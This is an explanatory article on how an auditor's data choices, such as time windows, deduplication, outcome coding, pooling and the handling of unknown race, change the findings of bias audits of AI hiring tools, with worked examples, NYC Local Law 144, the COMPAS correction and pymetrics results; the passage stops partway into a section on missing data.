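# How an Evaluator's Data Choices Change What an AI Audit Finds

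## What an AI audit measures and where the analyst chooses

An AI audit is a structured test of an AI system's outcomes against a stated standard. Many audits look for differences between demographic groups, for instance whether a tool that screens job applications recommends Black applicants as often as White ones. The auditor takes the records of what the tool did, groups the people in them by a protected attribute (a characteristic such as race or sex on which the law forbids discrimination), and compares how each group fared. New York City has required such audits for automated hiring tools since 2023, and employers there must publish the figures.

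Two auditors can examine the same tool with the same records and reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake. Before calculating anything, each must decide which applications to count, how to handle people whose race or sex wasn't recorded, and whether a group of twenty people is large enough to report on. These decisions are analyst choices, meaning that another competent analyst could have made them differently when turning the raw records into a reported result.

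### Selection rates and impact ratios

Suppose an employer runs a screening tool on 2,000 job applications and records which ones the tool recommends for interview. The application form had an optional question about race, and 500 people skipped it. This invented example leaves out sex to keep the arithmetic short.

| Group | Applications | Recommended | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
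| White | 800 | 400 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Black | 300 | 126 | 42% | 0.84 |
| Asian | 240 | 108 | 45% | 0.90 |
| Hispanic | 140 | 63 | 45% | 0.90 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 20 | 6 | 30% | 0.60 |
| Unknown | 500 | 230 | 46% | none |
| All | 2,000 | 933 | 46.7% | none |

The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the tool recommends or advances. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group, in this case White applicants. For Black applicants it is 0.42 / 0.50 = 0.84. Applicants of unknown race have a selection rate but no impact ratio, because they belong to the other five groups in unknown proportions.

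### Two yardsticks that disagree

An auditor needs a threshold to turn a ratio into a verdict, and the usual one in the United States is the four-fifths rule. Under the guidelines in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the selection procedure works to a group's disadvantage. In the invented data, only one group, the 20 American Indian or Alaska Native applicants, falls below the threshold, with a ratio of 0.60. Two more recommendations would have raised that ratio to exactly 0.80.

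That fragility is the reason for a significance test, with which an auditor asks how often chance alone would produce a gap at least this large if the tool really treated both groups alike. For two selection rates the standard method is the two-proportion z-test:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate of both groups combined. By convention, analysts call a result significant when z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time.

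For White and Black applicants, p is 526 / 1,100 = 0.478, the denominator is 0.0338, and z is 0.08 / 0.0338 = 2.37. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about 1.8% of the time, so the difference is significant, even though the impact ratio of 0.84 passes the four-fifths rule. For the 20 American Indian or Alaska Native applicants, the ratio of 0.60 is well below the rule's threshold, but the difference is not significant. Their z is only 1.77, and chance would produce a gap at least that large nearly 8% of the time.

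Two auditors can therefore report different findings from the same table without either making an arithmetic error. One can apply the four-fifths rule, leave out the group of 20 as too small, and report a lowest ratio of 0.84 and no evidence of adverse impact. The other can run the z-test and report that the tool recommends Black applicants significantly less often than White applicants.

Each measure has a known weakness. The z-test depends heavily on the number of records. With the same selection rates but half as many applicants, z for the Black–White gap drops to 1.67 and the finding is no longer significant. The four-fifths rule ignores the number of records. *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule*, a statistical paper published soon after the guidelines appeared, showed that the rule can produce large errors in both directions, false alarms and misses. The invented data can illustrate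 both. If the White rate is held at 50% and the tool is perfectly even-handed, a group of 20 would still fall below the four-fifths line about 13% of the time by chance. If the tool instead recommends Black applicants at a rate of 39%, a true ratio of 0.78, the observed ratio in a sample of 300 would still be 0.80 or higher nearly 40% of the time.

Under the federal guidelines, smaller differences may still count as adverse impact if they are both statistically and practically significant, and larger differences may not count if they are based on small numbers and are not statistically significant. An auditor who reports only whether each ratio is above 0.8 omits these qualifications.

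### A rule of thumb, not the legal test

Neither calculation settles whether an employer has broken the law. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, a selection procedure can be unlawful because of its effects, whatever the employer intended. Lawyers call this disparate impact. According to the employment law firm Ogletree Deakins, a plaintiff must first show that a particular procedure causes a disparate impact, and the employer must then prove that the procedure is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Courts have used both the four-fifths rule and significance tests at the first stage, and the two often conflict, as they do in the table above. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, called the four-fifths rule a "general rule of thumb" in its 2023 guidance on AI. It also cautioned that an employer who meets the rule may not have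 complied with the statute, according to Manatt's *EEOC Takes On Title VII and AI*.

The EEOC plans to rescind the guidelines that contain the rule. According to Ogletree Deakins, the agency's published agenda projected that it would take final action in November 2026 and that the change would take effect in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. The federal personnel office has already removed references to the guidelines from its own regulations, effective July 31, though the law firm NT Lakis expects little practical impact on private employers. Title VII has not changed, and private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring disparate-impact claims. Auditors will probably keep calculating impact ratios, if only because New York City requires them.

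### What New York City requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) is the main working example of a law that requires employers to commission an audit. It prohibits them from using an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has conducted a "bias audit" of it within the past year. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which has enforced the law since July 2023, set the required calculations in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023).

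For a tool that selects or classifies applicants, the auditor calculates a selection rate and an impact ratio for each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two, such as Hispanic women. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the scoring rate, which is the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. This is a convenient substitute, but it measures how often members of a group score in the top half, even if the employer interviews only the top 5% of scorers.

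The employer must then publish the date of the audit, the source of the data with an explanation of it, the date on which it began using the tool, and the number of applicants, the rate and the impact ratio for every category. Three provisions of the rule deal with the data itself:

- The auditor leaves people of unknown race or sex out of the calculations but has to state how many there are.
- The auditor may leave a category that makes up less than 2% of the data out of the impact ratios, but has to justify this and still publish the group's size and rate.
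- The auditor may pool records from several employers, though an employer who has already used the tool can rely on the pooled audit only if it contributed its own records.

In the invented data, the 2% provision covers the 20 American Indian or Alaska Native applicants, who account for 1% of all applications and 1.3% of those with a known race. The auditor may therefore omit their ratio of 0.60. The published summary would still show the group's 20 applicants and 30% rate, so a reader could calculate the ratio by dividing that rate by the White rate.

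The law sets no pass mark for an audit. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to common questions, confirms that the law requires no particular action whatever the results, though other discrimination laws still apply. The department has also set no requirement for statistical significance. The rule lets an employer use test data (data that does not come from real use of the tool) when there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, but the auditor decides what that phrase means.

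The rule also takes its race and sex categories from the EEO-1, a form on which large employers reported the makeup of their workforce to the EEOC each year. The EEOC (2026) proposed in July to abolish the report, calling it a burden on employers. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule* (2026) reported that the commissioners voted 2–1 on December 8 to do so, but the city's rule still uses the form to define its categories.

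### From the records to the verdict

Even where the formulas are fixed, as in New York, much of the work before them is open. In an article for the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, practising auditors described several of the questions they had to settle case by case in the first round of audits. Put in the order in which an auditor meets them, and with the ones that arise outside New York added, the choices are these:

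1. **Which applications count.** The auditor picks a period, a region and a set of jobs. The IAPP article mentions one, two or three years or more as reasonable periods. Someone may also have applied for dozens of posts at the same firm. Counting every application may skew the data, but filtering out repeats by hand can look like cherry-picking.
2. **Whose applications count.** An employer can rely on its own records or a pool. The rule sets no minimum share for the employer's own records in the pool, and the employers in it need not have been hiring for the same kind of job.
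3. **What counts as selection.** A tool may sort people into more than two classes, say strong, possible and weak. The auditor can keep the classes, collapse them into yes and no, or convert them into something like a score.
4. **What to do about unknowns.** The auditor can leave them out, work out the lowest and highest values the result could take, or infer their race from other information. DCWP does not accept inferred data in a bias audit.
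5. **How to count people whose race is inferred.** The auditor can assign each person to the likeliest group or divide each person among groups according to the probabilities.
6. **Which groups to merge or leave out.** Small groups give unstable figures, and larger merged groups can hide a difference.
7. **What to compare, and by which test.** This covers the choice of comparison group and the choice between the four-fifths rule, a significance test and both.

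A complete set of answers is called a specification. Even with only two options at each step, there are 96 specifications, counting the fifth step only for auditors who infer race. An auditor can run every defensible specification and report all the results, which is called multiverse analysis.

Small changes in the counts are enough to affect the audit's result. In the invented data, seven fewer recommendations among the 300 Black applicants would lower their impact ratio from 0.84 to 0.79, and the auditor does not know the race of 500 people.

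### Mistakes, choices and manipulation

Some disagreements between audits come from errors rather than choices. The model audit in DCWP's rule contains an example. Its table by race has 408 Hispanic applicants, of whom the tool selected 204, for an impact ratio of 0.97. The table that divides each race by sex has 205 Hispanic men and 190 Hispanic women, 395 in all, with 172 selected, for a ratio of 0.84. The table by sex fits the smaller count, since it totals 2,571 applicants, 13 fewer than the 2,584 in the table by race. The same mismatch appears in the city's published code, *The Rules of the City of New York*. No auditor could defend both figures, and the remedy is to find the right one and correct the other. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected 116 published audits for *Auditing the Audits* and found similar errors, including selection rates that do not match the counts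 in the same table.

Correcting an audit's errors would not remove its defensible choices. A choice is defensible if the analyst can give a reason that a competent colleague would accept, even if the colleague would have chosen differently. Suppose the invented tool had recommended 12 of the 20 American Indian or Alaska Native applicants instead of 6. Their rate of 60% would be the highest, and the ratio for Black applicants would fall from 0.84 to 0.70. One auditor might accept that result because the definition plainly calls for comparison with the most-selected group. Another might exclude the group as under 2% of the data and keep comparing the others with White applicants. That auditor would also have a good statistical reason, since 20 people should not set the standard for the other 1,480.

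Manipulation can involve exactly the same calculations as a legitimate choice. An auditor who tries several periods, groupings and tests, then publishes only the combination that makes the tool look fair, is fairness hacking. The term comes from p-hacking, which means rerunning a statistical analysis until it gives a significant result, but fairness hacking usually aims to make a significant result disappear. Suppose the 2,000 applications cover two years, evenly split and with the same selection rates in each. An auditor who uses only the second year gets a z of 1.67 for the gap between Black and White applicants and can report no significant difference. That would be the right period to use if the vendor had replaced the tool's model after the first year. It would be manipulation if the auditor chose it after running both years and disliking the result, yet the published table would be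 identical. DCWP advises that an audit limited to a particular period should explain why. The explanation is more credible if the auditor wrote it down before running the test.

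## Selecting, cleaning and pooling the records

Auditors usually receive an export from a recruitment system rather than a finished table like the one for the 2,000 invented applications. The export may contain several years of applications, including repeat applications from the same person, entries from the developers' own test accounts and applications abandoned halfway.

The arithmetic is the same whichever of these rows the auditor leaves out. Suppose the tool recommended r of a group's n applications, and the auditor removes m of the n, including q that the tool recommended. The group's selection rate changes from r/n to (r − q)/(n − m). It rises if the tool recommended the removed applications less often than the rest of the group's, and falls if it recommended them more often. Removing ten unusual records can therefore change the verdict, even though removing 200 typical ones may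 leave the impact ratio unchanged.

### The time window

An auditor who chooses a period excludes everyone who applied outside it. Suppose again that the 2,000 applications cover two years, and that the vendor replaced the tool's model after the first. The tool recommended 50% of white applicants in each year. It recommended 54 of the 150 Black applicants in the first year and 72 of the 150 in the second. The impact ratio is 0.72 for the first year, 0.96 for the second and 0.84 for both combined. The second-year figure is the right one for an employer deciding whether to keep the tool, while the first-year figure matters more to someone the old model did not recommend.

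In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2024) pointed out that New York's law allowed companies to use audit data from anywhere and any period. The population breakdowns in some published audits made them suspect that the data did not come from New York at all. They recommended limiting audits to data from the last 12 months and including data from hiring in the city.

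The period covered by the data matters more in some audits than in others. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited Barcelona's public employment agency, Barcelona Activa, using about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings from September 2017 to September 2022. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so an auditor with only one year of data could have found a large gap or a small one, depending on the year.

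In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) found more stability in US census data. They trained a model on 2014 records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 and tested it on each year up to 2018. Its accuracy fell slightly, but the racial gap in its predictions barely changed. The gap varied far more when they trained a model on one state's records and tested it on another's. This is a reason not to compensate for a short period of data by adding records from other places.

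### ProPublica's faulty cutoff

A time window can also be plainly wrong. The best-known example concerns COMPAS, a score that some courts use to predict whether a defendant will offend again. In 2016, ProPublica journalists matched the 2013 and 2014 scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with arrest records through March 2016, and reported that the score was biased against Black defendants. Researchers have since tested many fairness methods on the same data.

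Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, plotted the defendants by the date of their score and found a mistake. Knowing whether someone had a new arrest within two years requires two years of observation, so the data should include nobody scored after April 1, 2014. ProPublica applied this cutoff only to people without a new arrest, which left in 998 people who were scored after the cutoff and had a new arrest. Removing them cuts the dataset from 7,214 people to 6,216 and the two-year recidivism rate from 45.1% to 36.2%.

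The percentages below are calculated from the counts Barenstein published for each race. As in ProPublica's analysis, a "high" score here includes scores the vendor labels medium.

| Measure | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 3,139 | 2,454 | 2,132 |
| New arrest within two years | 51.4% | 42.8% | 39.4% | 30.2% |
| High score among people without a new arrest (false positive rate) | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
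| Low score among people with a new arrest (false negative rate) | 28.0% | 27.9% | 47.7% | 48.8% |
| New arrest among people with a high score (precision) | 63.0% | 54.6% | 59.1% | 48.6% |

ProPublica's central finding still holds. Among people without a new arrest, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as White defendants to have a high score. The mistake did not affect the data on these people, so it could not change the false positive rate, which is calculated only from them. It could have changed the false negative rate but hardly did, because 62% of the 998 extra people had high scores, compared with 63% of the other people with a new arrest.

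The correction changes the recidivism rates and everything that depends on them, including precision. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, had defended the score by pointing out that its precision was similar for both races. In the corrected data, the difference in precision grows from 3.8 percentage points to 6.0, with a high score more often followed by a new arrest for Black defendants than for White ones. Applying the z-test from the previous section to Barenstein's counts gives 1.957 for the original data, just below the 1.96 threshold, and 2.67 for the corrected data, so the difference is statistically significant only after the correction.

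Northpointe's analysts had used the same faulty file without noticing the problem, as had two criminal justice academics and a court official who wrote a separate rejoinder to ProPublica. Barenstein found the problem with a simple histogram of dates, split by outcome. An auditor of a hiring tool can run the same check. If an employer records invitations immediately but rejections only when it closes a vacancy, data exported midway through the hiring season will contain nearly all the recent invitations but few of the recent rejections.

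### Repeat applicants and test accounts

Removing duplicates deletes a person's repeat applications but keeps one record for that person. Suppose 60 of the 300 Black applications came from ten people who each applied six times and never got a recommendation, and no White applicant applied twice. Counting each person once leaves 250 Black applicants with 126 recommendations, which raises their rate from 42% to 50.4%, slightly above the White rate. If the tool rejected someone in March and recommended the same person in June, the auditor also has to choose whether to count the first result, the last or the best.

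Repeated records affect the significance test even when they don't change the ratio, because the z-test treats every row as independent. If the 2,000 applications came from 1,000 people who each applied twice and got the same answer, the ratio for Black applicants would still be 0.84, but the correct z would be 1.67 instead of 2.37.

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to employers that used pymetrics, a vendor that scores applicants on how they play online games. More than half a million people applied more than once. Pymetrics reuses a person's game results for 330 days, so a second application in that time gives the model much the same information as the first. Bommasani and colleagues removed applications that were essentially identical and kept those to different positions, which is reasonable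 when the question is how each position treated its applicants.

Test accounts are easier to justify removing because no applicant is behind them, but an auditor has to find them first. Suppose ten of the 2,010 records were dummy applications made by the vendor's engineers, who left the race question on the first option in an alphabetical menu, American Indian or Alaska Native. If the tool recommended all ten, that group would have 16 recommendations from 30 applications. Its 53% selection rate would be the highest of any group, and the ratio for Black applicants would fall from 0.84 to 0.79, which fails the four-fifths rule. At pymetrics, the researchers removed whole models that had never evaluated a real applicant.

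### Unfinished and withdrawn applications

Most auditors, including Bommasani and colleagues, exclude people who abandon an application before the tool scores them. The argument for excluding them is that the tool never judged them. However, an assessment may itself drive people away, perhaps because it is long or doesn't work on a phone, and an audit that excludes them cannot detect this.

Suppose another 40 White and 50 Black applicants, not included in the table, started the invented tool's assessment and gave up. If the auditor counts them as not recommended, the White rate becomes 400/840, or 47.6%, and the Black rate 126/350, or 36%. The ratio drops from 0.84 to 0.76. Either ratio is defensible as long as the auditor says whether the published figure includes the applicants who gave up.

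Withdrawals after a recommendation call for different treatment. If 40 White applicants accepted other jobs after the tool recommended them and the auditor deletes them, the White rate falls to 360/760 and the ratio rises to 0.89. An audit of the tool should keep these applicants because the tool had already recommended them, though an audit of final hires might reasonably drop them.

Some people leave no record. At Barcelona Activa, staff search a commercial platform for candidates, and nobody records whom the search leaves out. Galdón-Clavell found no candidates aged 55 or over in the data, although people that age make up 15.6% of the city's labor force. An impact ratio can't be calculated for this group because the denominator would be zero. Only comparison with an outside source, the Spanish labor force survey, revealed the absence.

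### Records joined to the wrong person

Outcomes and demographic details often sit in separate files, which the auditor joins by name, date of birth or an ID number. ProPublica matched scores to arrest records this way. When it checked a random sample of 400 cases, it found wrong matches in 3.75% of them, mostly because of misspelled names or incorrect dates of birth.

Random matching errors make groups look more alike than they are, because each wrongly matched person gets a random stranger's outcome. If this happened to 3.75% of the invented applicants, the ratio for Black applicants would be about 0.846 instead of 0.840. At 20%, it would be 0.87. The effect is small unless the matching is very poor, but it always makes the tool look fairer. Errors that mainly affect one group, for instance because software mishandles hyphenated or transliterated names, can move the ratio either way.

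Failed matches also remove people from the data. Barenstein reports that ProPublica started with 11,757 people and dropped 719 for whom it could not find case information. It also dropped the last 756 ID numbers in the file, for no reason that Barenstein could discover, and kept one date for each of the 688 people who had several. Those groups overlap, and none of them changes the main result much. Still, readers can't judge whether the 756 should have been excluded without knowing why ProPublica dropped them.

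Errors in an employer's ID can change the comparison itself. The pymetrics data listed several employers under the same organization number, and Bommasani and colleagues had to separate them. They discussed all four of their cleaning steps with the company's data scientists and reported that the steps had minimal effects on the data. They deliberately kept the processing light and did not smooth away outliers.

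### Coding the outcome

An auditor's definition of "selected" changes who counts in the numerator of the selection rate, though everyone stays in the data. A pymetrics model gives each applicant a score from 0 to 1, and the company recommended that the researchers count a score above 0.5 as "recommend". Some employers see three categories, with "highly recommend" at the top, and others see five. Suppose the invented tool also had a top category, containing 160 of the White applicants and 36 of the Black ones. Counting only that category as selected gives rates of 20% and 12% and a ratio of 0.60. That ratio is the one that matters to applicants if recruiters call only people in the top category.

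More than 300 papers on algorithmic fairness had used the Adult dataset by 2021. The data comes from a 1994 US census survey, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. That cutoff is at the 76th percentile of income for the whole population, the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women, so a model can be right about most women and most Black people simply by predicting a low income. A standard model is 85% accurate overall, but 92.7% accurate for women and 91.4% for Black people.

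Ding and colleagues rebuilt the dataset from the original survey, including each person's actual income, so that they could move the cutoff. They trained models at cutoffs from about $6,000 to $70,000 and measured the gaps between groups in selection rate (the share of people predicted to be above the cutoff) and true positive rate (the share of people really above the cutoff whom the model identifies). Both gaps varied substantially with the cutoff, and using $50,000 often understated the problem. Equalizing the groups' rates also reduced accuracy much more near $25,000 than near $50,000, so a method for reducing bias could appear to sacrifice a little accuracy or a lot, depending on a cutoff that the dataset's creators had picked decades earlier. *FETA* (2022), a paper on training fairer neural networks, moved the cutoff to $30,000 because the unfairness in these results was most severe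 there.

The effect of an income cutoff also depends on who is in the data. *Smallset Timelines* (2022) used 2015 census records with a cutoff of $36,000 in California. With the usual filters, which drop people who did not work or earned almost nothing, 43.8% of women were above the cutoff. Without those two filters, 29.4% were. Across models trained with four combinations of filter and cutoff, the gap between men and women in predicted high earners changed significantly in California but not in Connecticut or Utah. An analyst therefore can't tell from one state whether the choice will matter in another.

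Sometimes the recorded outcome is a proxy for something nobody recorded. In the COMPAS data, "recidivism" means a new arrest. Heavier policing of a neighborhood will therefore raise the measured rate for its residents even if they behave the same as everyone else, and no cutoff can correct for this.

### Automated cleaning

Many data teams run software that flags suspicious values and repairs them without human review. Guha, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Data Cleaning can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-Based Decision Making*, tested how this affects gaps between groups. They searched five datasets on income, credit and heart disease for missing values, outliers and probable errors in the recorded outcome. Their software filled in missing values and replaced outliers with an average or a common value, and flipped outcomes that looked wrong. They trained 26,400 models on the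 repaired and unrepaired versions and checked whether each repair made a statistically significant difference.

The effect of repairing missing values depended on the fairness measure. The table gives the share of test configurations in which the repair significantly widened or narrowed the gap. In the rest, it made no significant difference.

| Gap between groups in | Sex, race or age alone: wider | Sex, race or age alone: narrower | Two combined: wider | Two combined: narrower |
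|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 36.1% | 24.1% | 38.9% | 22.2% |
| True positive rate | 37.0% | 14.8% | 22.2% | 27.8% |
| Precision | 22.2% | 30.6% | 5.6% | 51.9% |

Repairing outliers looked worse. For groups defined by one attribute, it widened the gap in true positive rates in 48.7% of configurations and narrowed it in 3.7%, and it reduced accuracy in nearly half. Correcting suspected errors in the outcome usually improved accuracy, and it tended to narrow the gap in true positive rates but widen the gap in precision.

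Two features of the experiment limit what an auditor can take from it. First, most models can't handle missing values, so even in the unrepaired version the researchers had deleted incomplete rows from the training data and filled the blanks in the test data. For missing values, "wider" therefore means wider than after deletion, not wider than with raw data. Second, the researchers retrained a model each time, whereas an auditor normally leaves the tool unchanged and cleans only the records used to judge it.

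For that auditor, the more useful result is whose records the software flags. In four of six comparisons by a single attribute, the disadvantaged group had missing values more often, so deleting incomplete rows would remove its members disproportionately. *Fairness and Missing Values* (2019) had already warned that this common default can bias a sample. Outlier detectors were inconsistent about which groups looked unusual. Across all the detectors, the share of a group flagged reached 51%, and a rule that marks half a group as errors should not run on audit data without human review.

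The order of the steps can also matter. In *Data Cleaning for Accurate, Fair, and Robust Models* (2019), researchers added duplicates to census data and got a less fair model when they corrected for bias before cleaning than when they cleaned first. Cleaning software can also contain errors. Guha and colleagues found that the benchmark program they had built on sometimes shuffled the names of the cleaning methods, so results appeared under the wrong method. They fixed the bug and ran the whole study twice to confirm the results. A 2024 survey, *Data Quality Awareness*, still listed the effect of cleaning methods on fairness as a question for research.

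### Pooling different jobs

An auditor with a clean set of records still has to decide whether to analyze them together. Suppose the White and Black applicants in the invented data had applied for two different jobs.

| | White applicants | White recommended | Black applicants | Black recommended | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 200 | 120 (60%) | 200 | 106 (53%) | 0.88 | 1.41 |
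| Job B | 600 | 280 (46.7%) | 100 | 20 (20%) | 0.43 | 4.99 |
| Both | 800 | 400 (50%) | 300 | 126 (42%) | 0.84 | 2.37 |

The pooled ratio passes the four-fifths rule, even though the tool recommends Black applicants for job B at less than half the White rate. Pooling hides this gap because the two groups applied for the jobs in different proportions. Two-thirds of the Black applicants applied for job A, for which the tool recommends more people, while three-quarters of the White applicants applied for job B. If Black applicants had split between the jobs as White applicants did, and their recommendation rate in each job had stayed the same, their pooled rate would have been 28% and the ratio 0.57.

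Pooling records across jobs can also create a disparity. For example, a tool might recommend 60% of both White and Black applicants for job A, and 20% of both for job B. If 600 White and 100 Black applicants choose job A, and 200 of each choose job B, the pooled rates are 50% for White applicants and 33% for Black applicants. The ratio is 0.67, although the two groups have equal rates within each job.

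The Barcelona audit found the first pattern in real data. Men and women had statistically indistinguishable shortlisting outcomes overall, but for mid-salary jobs the women's rate was 0.786 times the men's. That ratio is close enough to 0.8 to need some caution, especially since Galdón-Clavell divided the data by sector, contract, education and age as well as by salary, and more divisions make it more likely that a low ratio will appear by chance.

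### Adverse impact at pymetrics

The largest test of pooling comes from the pymetrics data. Bommasani and colleagues analyzed applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier combined applications across positions and found no difference large enough to prompt scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they pooled data from the roughly 40% of applicants who had reported their race. They then tested each position separately.

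They counted a position as having adverse impact on a group only if the group's impact ratio there was below 0.8 and the z-test was significant. Following federal guidance, they left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race. That minimum is low for a significance test. At a position with 20 White and 10 Black applicants where the model recommended half of the White applicants, the difference would be significant only if it recommended no more than one of the Black applicants.

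A test with a 5% false alarm rate would flag about 39 of 772 even-handed positions by chance, although the requirement of a ratio below 0.8 would remove some of those. The researchers therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which is meant to keep the expected share of false alarms among the accepted findings at or below 5%. An analyst lists the tests from the smallest p-value (the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large) to the largest. With 100 tests, the first p-value has to be below 0.0005, the second below 0.001, and so on up to 0.05 for the last. The analyst finds the last test on the list that meets its own limit and accepts it and every test before it.

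| Group | Pooled selection rate | Pooled impact ratio | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

The 82 positions received 39,986 applications from Black applicants, or 25.9% of all their applications. Among Black applicants, 30.7% applied to at least one of these positions. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, gives 26% as a share of applicants rather than applications. If the models had recommended Black applicants to these positions at the same rate as the most-selected group, another 11,513 of their applications would have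 gone forward.

The percentage of positions flagged depends on which positions are counted. The 82 flagged positions are 10.6% of the 772 that the researchers could test for Black applicants, but 4.7% of all 1,746. The other positions could still have similar gaps. The 82 had an average of 488 applications from Black applicants, while the average for the 772 can't have been more than about 200, and the z-test could have missed gaps at positions with fewer applications.

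Chance in small samples cannot account for the adverse impact found on Black applicants at 10.6% of positions. The same procedure found adverse impact on Hispanic applicants at only 0.8% of positions, although there were slightly fewer of them, and chance would have affected both groups in much the same way. Using the most-selected group at each position as the standard does exaggerate gaps, because a small group can come out on top by luck. This probably explains part of the difference between the pooled ratio of 0.90 for Black applicants and the paper's average of 0.839 across positions.

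The corrected figure is appropriate for estimating how common adverse impact is across a vendor's clients. Bommasani and colleagues noted that the uncorrected figure may be equally relevant to enforcement, since an agency could investigate a single employer without testing hundreds of others. Neither figure shows that an employer broke the law, because the researchers had no independent measure of how well applicants would have done the jobs and couldn't tell whether a less discriminatory model would have served the employers equally well.

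### When to pool

The argument for pooling is that a larger sample can reveal smaller gaps. Suppose the 800 White and 300 Black applicants had been spread evenly over ten jobs, with 80 and 30 applying to each. A gap in any one job would have to reach about 21 percentage points to be statistically significant, compared with less than 7 points in the pooled data. A tool with a 10-point gap in every job would probably pass most of the ten separate tests and fail the pooled one. For a small employer, pooling may be the only way to get a sample large enough to detect a gap.

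Bommasani and colleagues oppose pooling records across employers on both legal and statistical grounds. The federal guidelines assess adverse impact job by job because they exist to identify discrimination by a particular employer. Pooled data from 156 employers instead describes the vendor's average client. In Stanford HAI's example, a tool often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs, and the two patterns could cancel out when combined. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors measure impact for each position. They note that this may conflict with New York's guidance, whose worked example appears to merge a vendor's data from several employers.

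An evaluator can group the 1,746 pymetrics positions instead of pooling them all or analyzing each one separately. Pooling positions that use the same model is easier to justify than pooling positions that only share a vendor, and pymetrics had 555 models for these positions. Grouping by occupation is less safe because it can hide adverse impact, as it did in the pymetrics data for every major occupational group except architecture and engineering.

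An auditor can also compare applicants within each job and then combine the results, using a Mantel–Haenszel test. In the invented data, the tool recommended 56.5% of all White and Black applicants for job A. At that rate, it would have recommended 113 of the 200 Black applicants, but it recommended 106. For job B, the expected number was 42.9 and the actual number was 20. The total shortfall is about 30 recommendations, and the combined z is 4.42, much stronger evidence than the 2.37 from simple pooling. The test uses all 1,100 applicants, and differences in who applied for which job don't distort it. Gaps that run in opposite directions can still cancel out, as in the warehouse and finance example, so the auditor should publish the ratio for each job alongside the combined result.

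## Handling people whose race or sex is unknown

A quarter of the invented tool's 2,000 applicants skipped the question about race. The impact ratio of 0.84 for Black applicants excludes these 500 people, as New York requires, so it covers only the 300 Black applicants who answered. Real tools can have more missing data. About 60% of pymetrics applicants had no recorded race.

### Why the information is missing

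A blank race or sex field can mean that nobody asked, that the person declined to answer, or that the answer was lost between two computer systems. Sometimes the law discourages asking. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026) gives the example of the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which originally restricted lenders from collecting demographic data to keep them from using it to discriminate. France does not collect racial statistics. When the question is optional, respondents are self-selected, and the paper warns that this is a particular problem for sensitive attributes such as sexual orientation.

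A record that someone declined to give their race or sex may be false. In *Bank of America, N.A.* (2023), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US financial regulator, found that hundreds of the bank's loan officers had failed to ask mortgage applicants for their race, ethnicity and sex, and had recorded that the applicants chose not to answer. The bank paid a $12 million penalty and improved its compliance system, and the CFPB ended its order against the bank in June 2025.

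People's answers about race can also be lost when records are transferred between systems. *Assessing disparities through missing race and ethnicity data* (Banschbach, Singleton and colleagues, 2024) examined a registry of 2,359 children with arthritis at six US medical centers. Race was missing for 29% of the children overall, but the share ranged from 0.5% at one center to 99% at another. The center with 99% missing was the only one to upload its records electronically, and nobody had connected the race field in its own system to the registry's.

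Separate codes for these reasons help an auditor choose a remedy. English emergency departments use three. *Using classification and regression trees (CART) to investigate unknown ethnicity records* found that 14.91% of their records had no known ethnicity: 7.75% were "not stated", 5.67% "not known" and 1.50% blank. Unknowns were more common among younger patients and those who spent less time in the department. *Ethnicity data resource in population-wide health records*, which covers 61.8 million people in England, found a similar age pattern and also found that 58.6% of people without a recorded ethnicity were male, compared with 48.9% of those whose ethnicity was in the main dataset. So an auditor should not assume that people with unknown ethnicity are a random sample of everyone in the records.

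### When dropping unknowns is safe

Statisticians classify missing data by what the gaps depend on. Applied to race in a hiring audit, the definitions given by Hughes, Heron and colleagues (2019), in *Accounting for missing data in statistical analyses*, are as follows:

- **Missing completely at random:** the gaps have nothing to do with the people. For example, a website fault deletes a random quarter of the answers.
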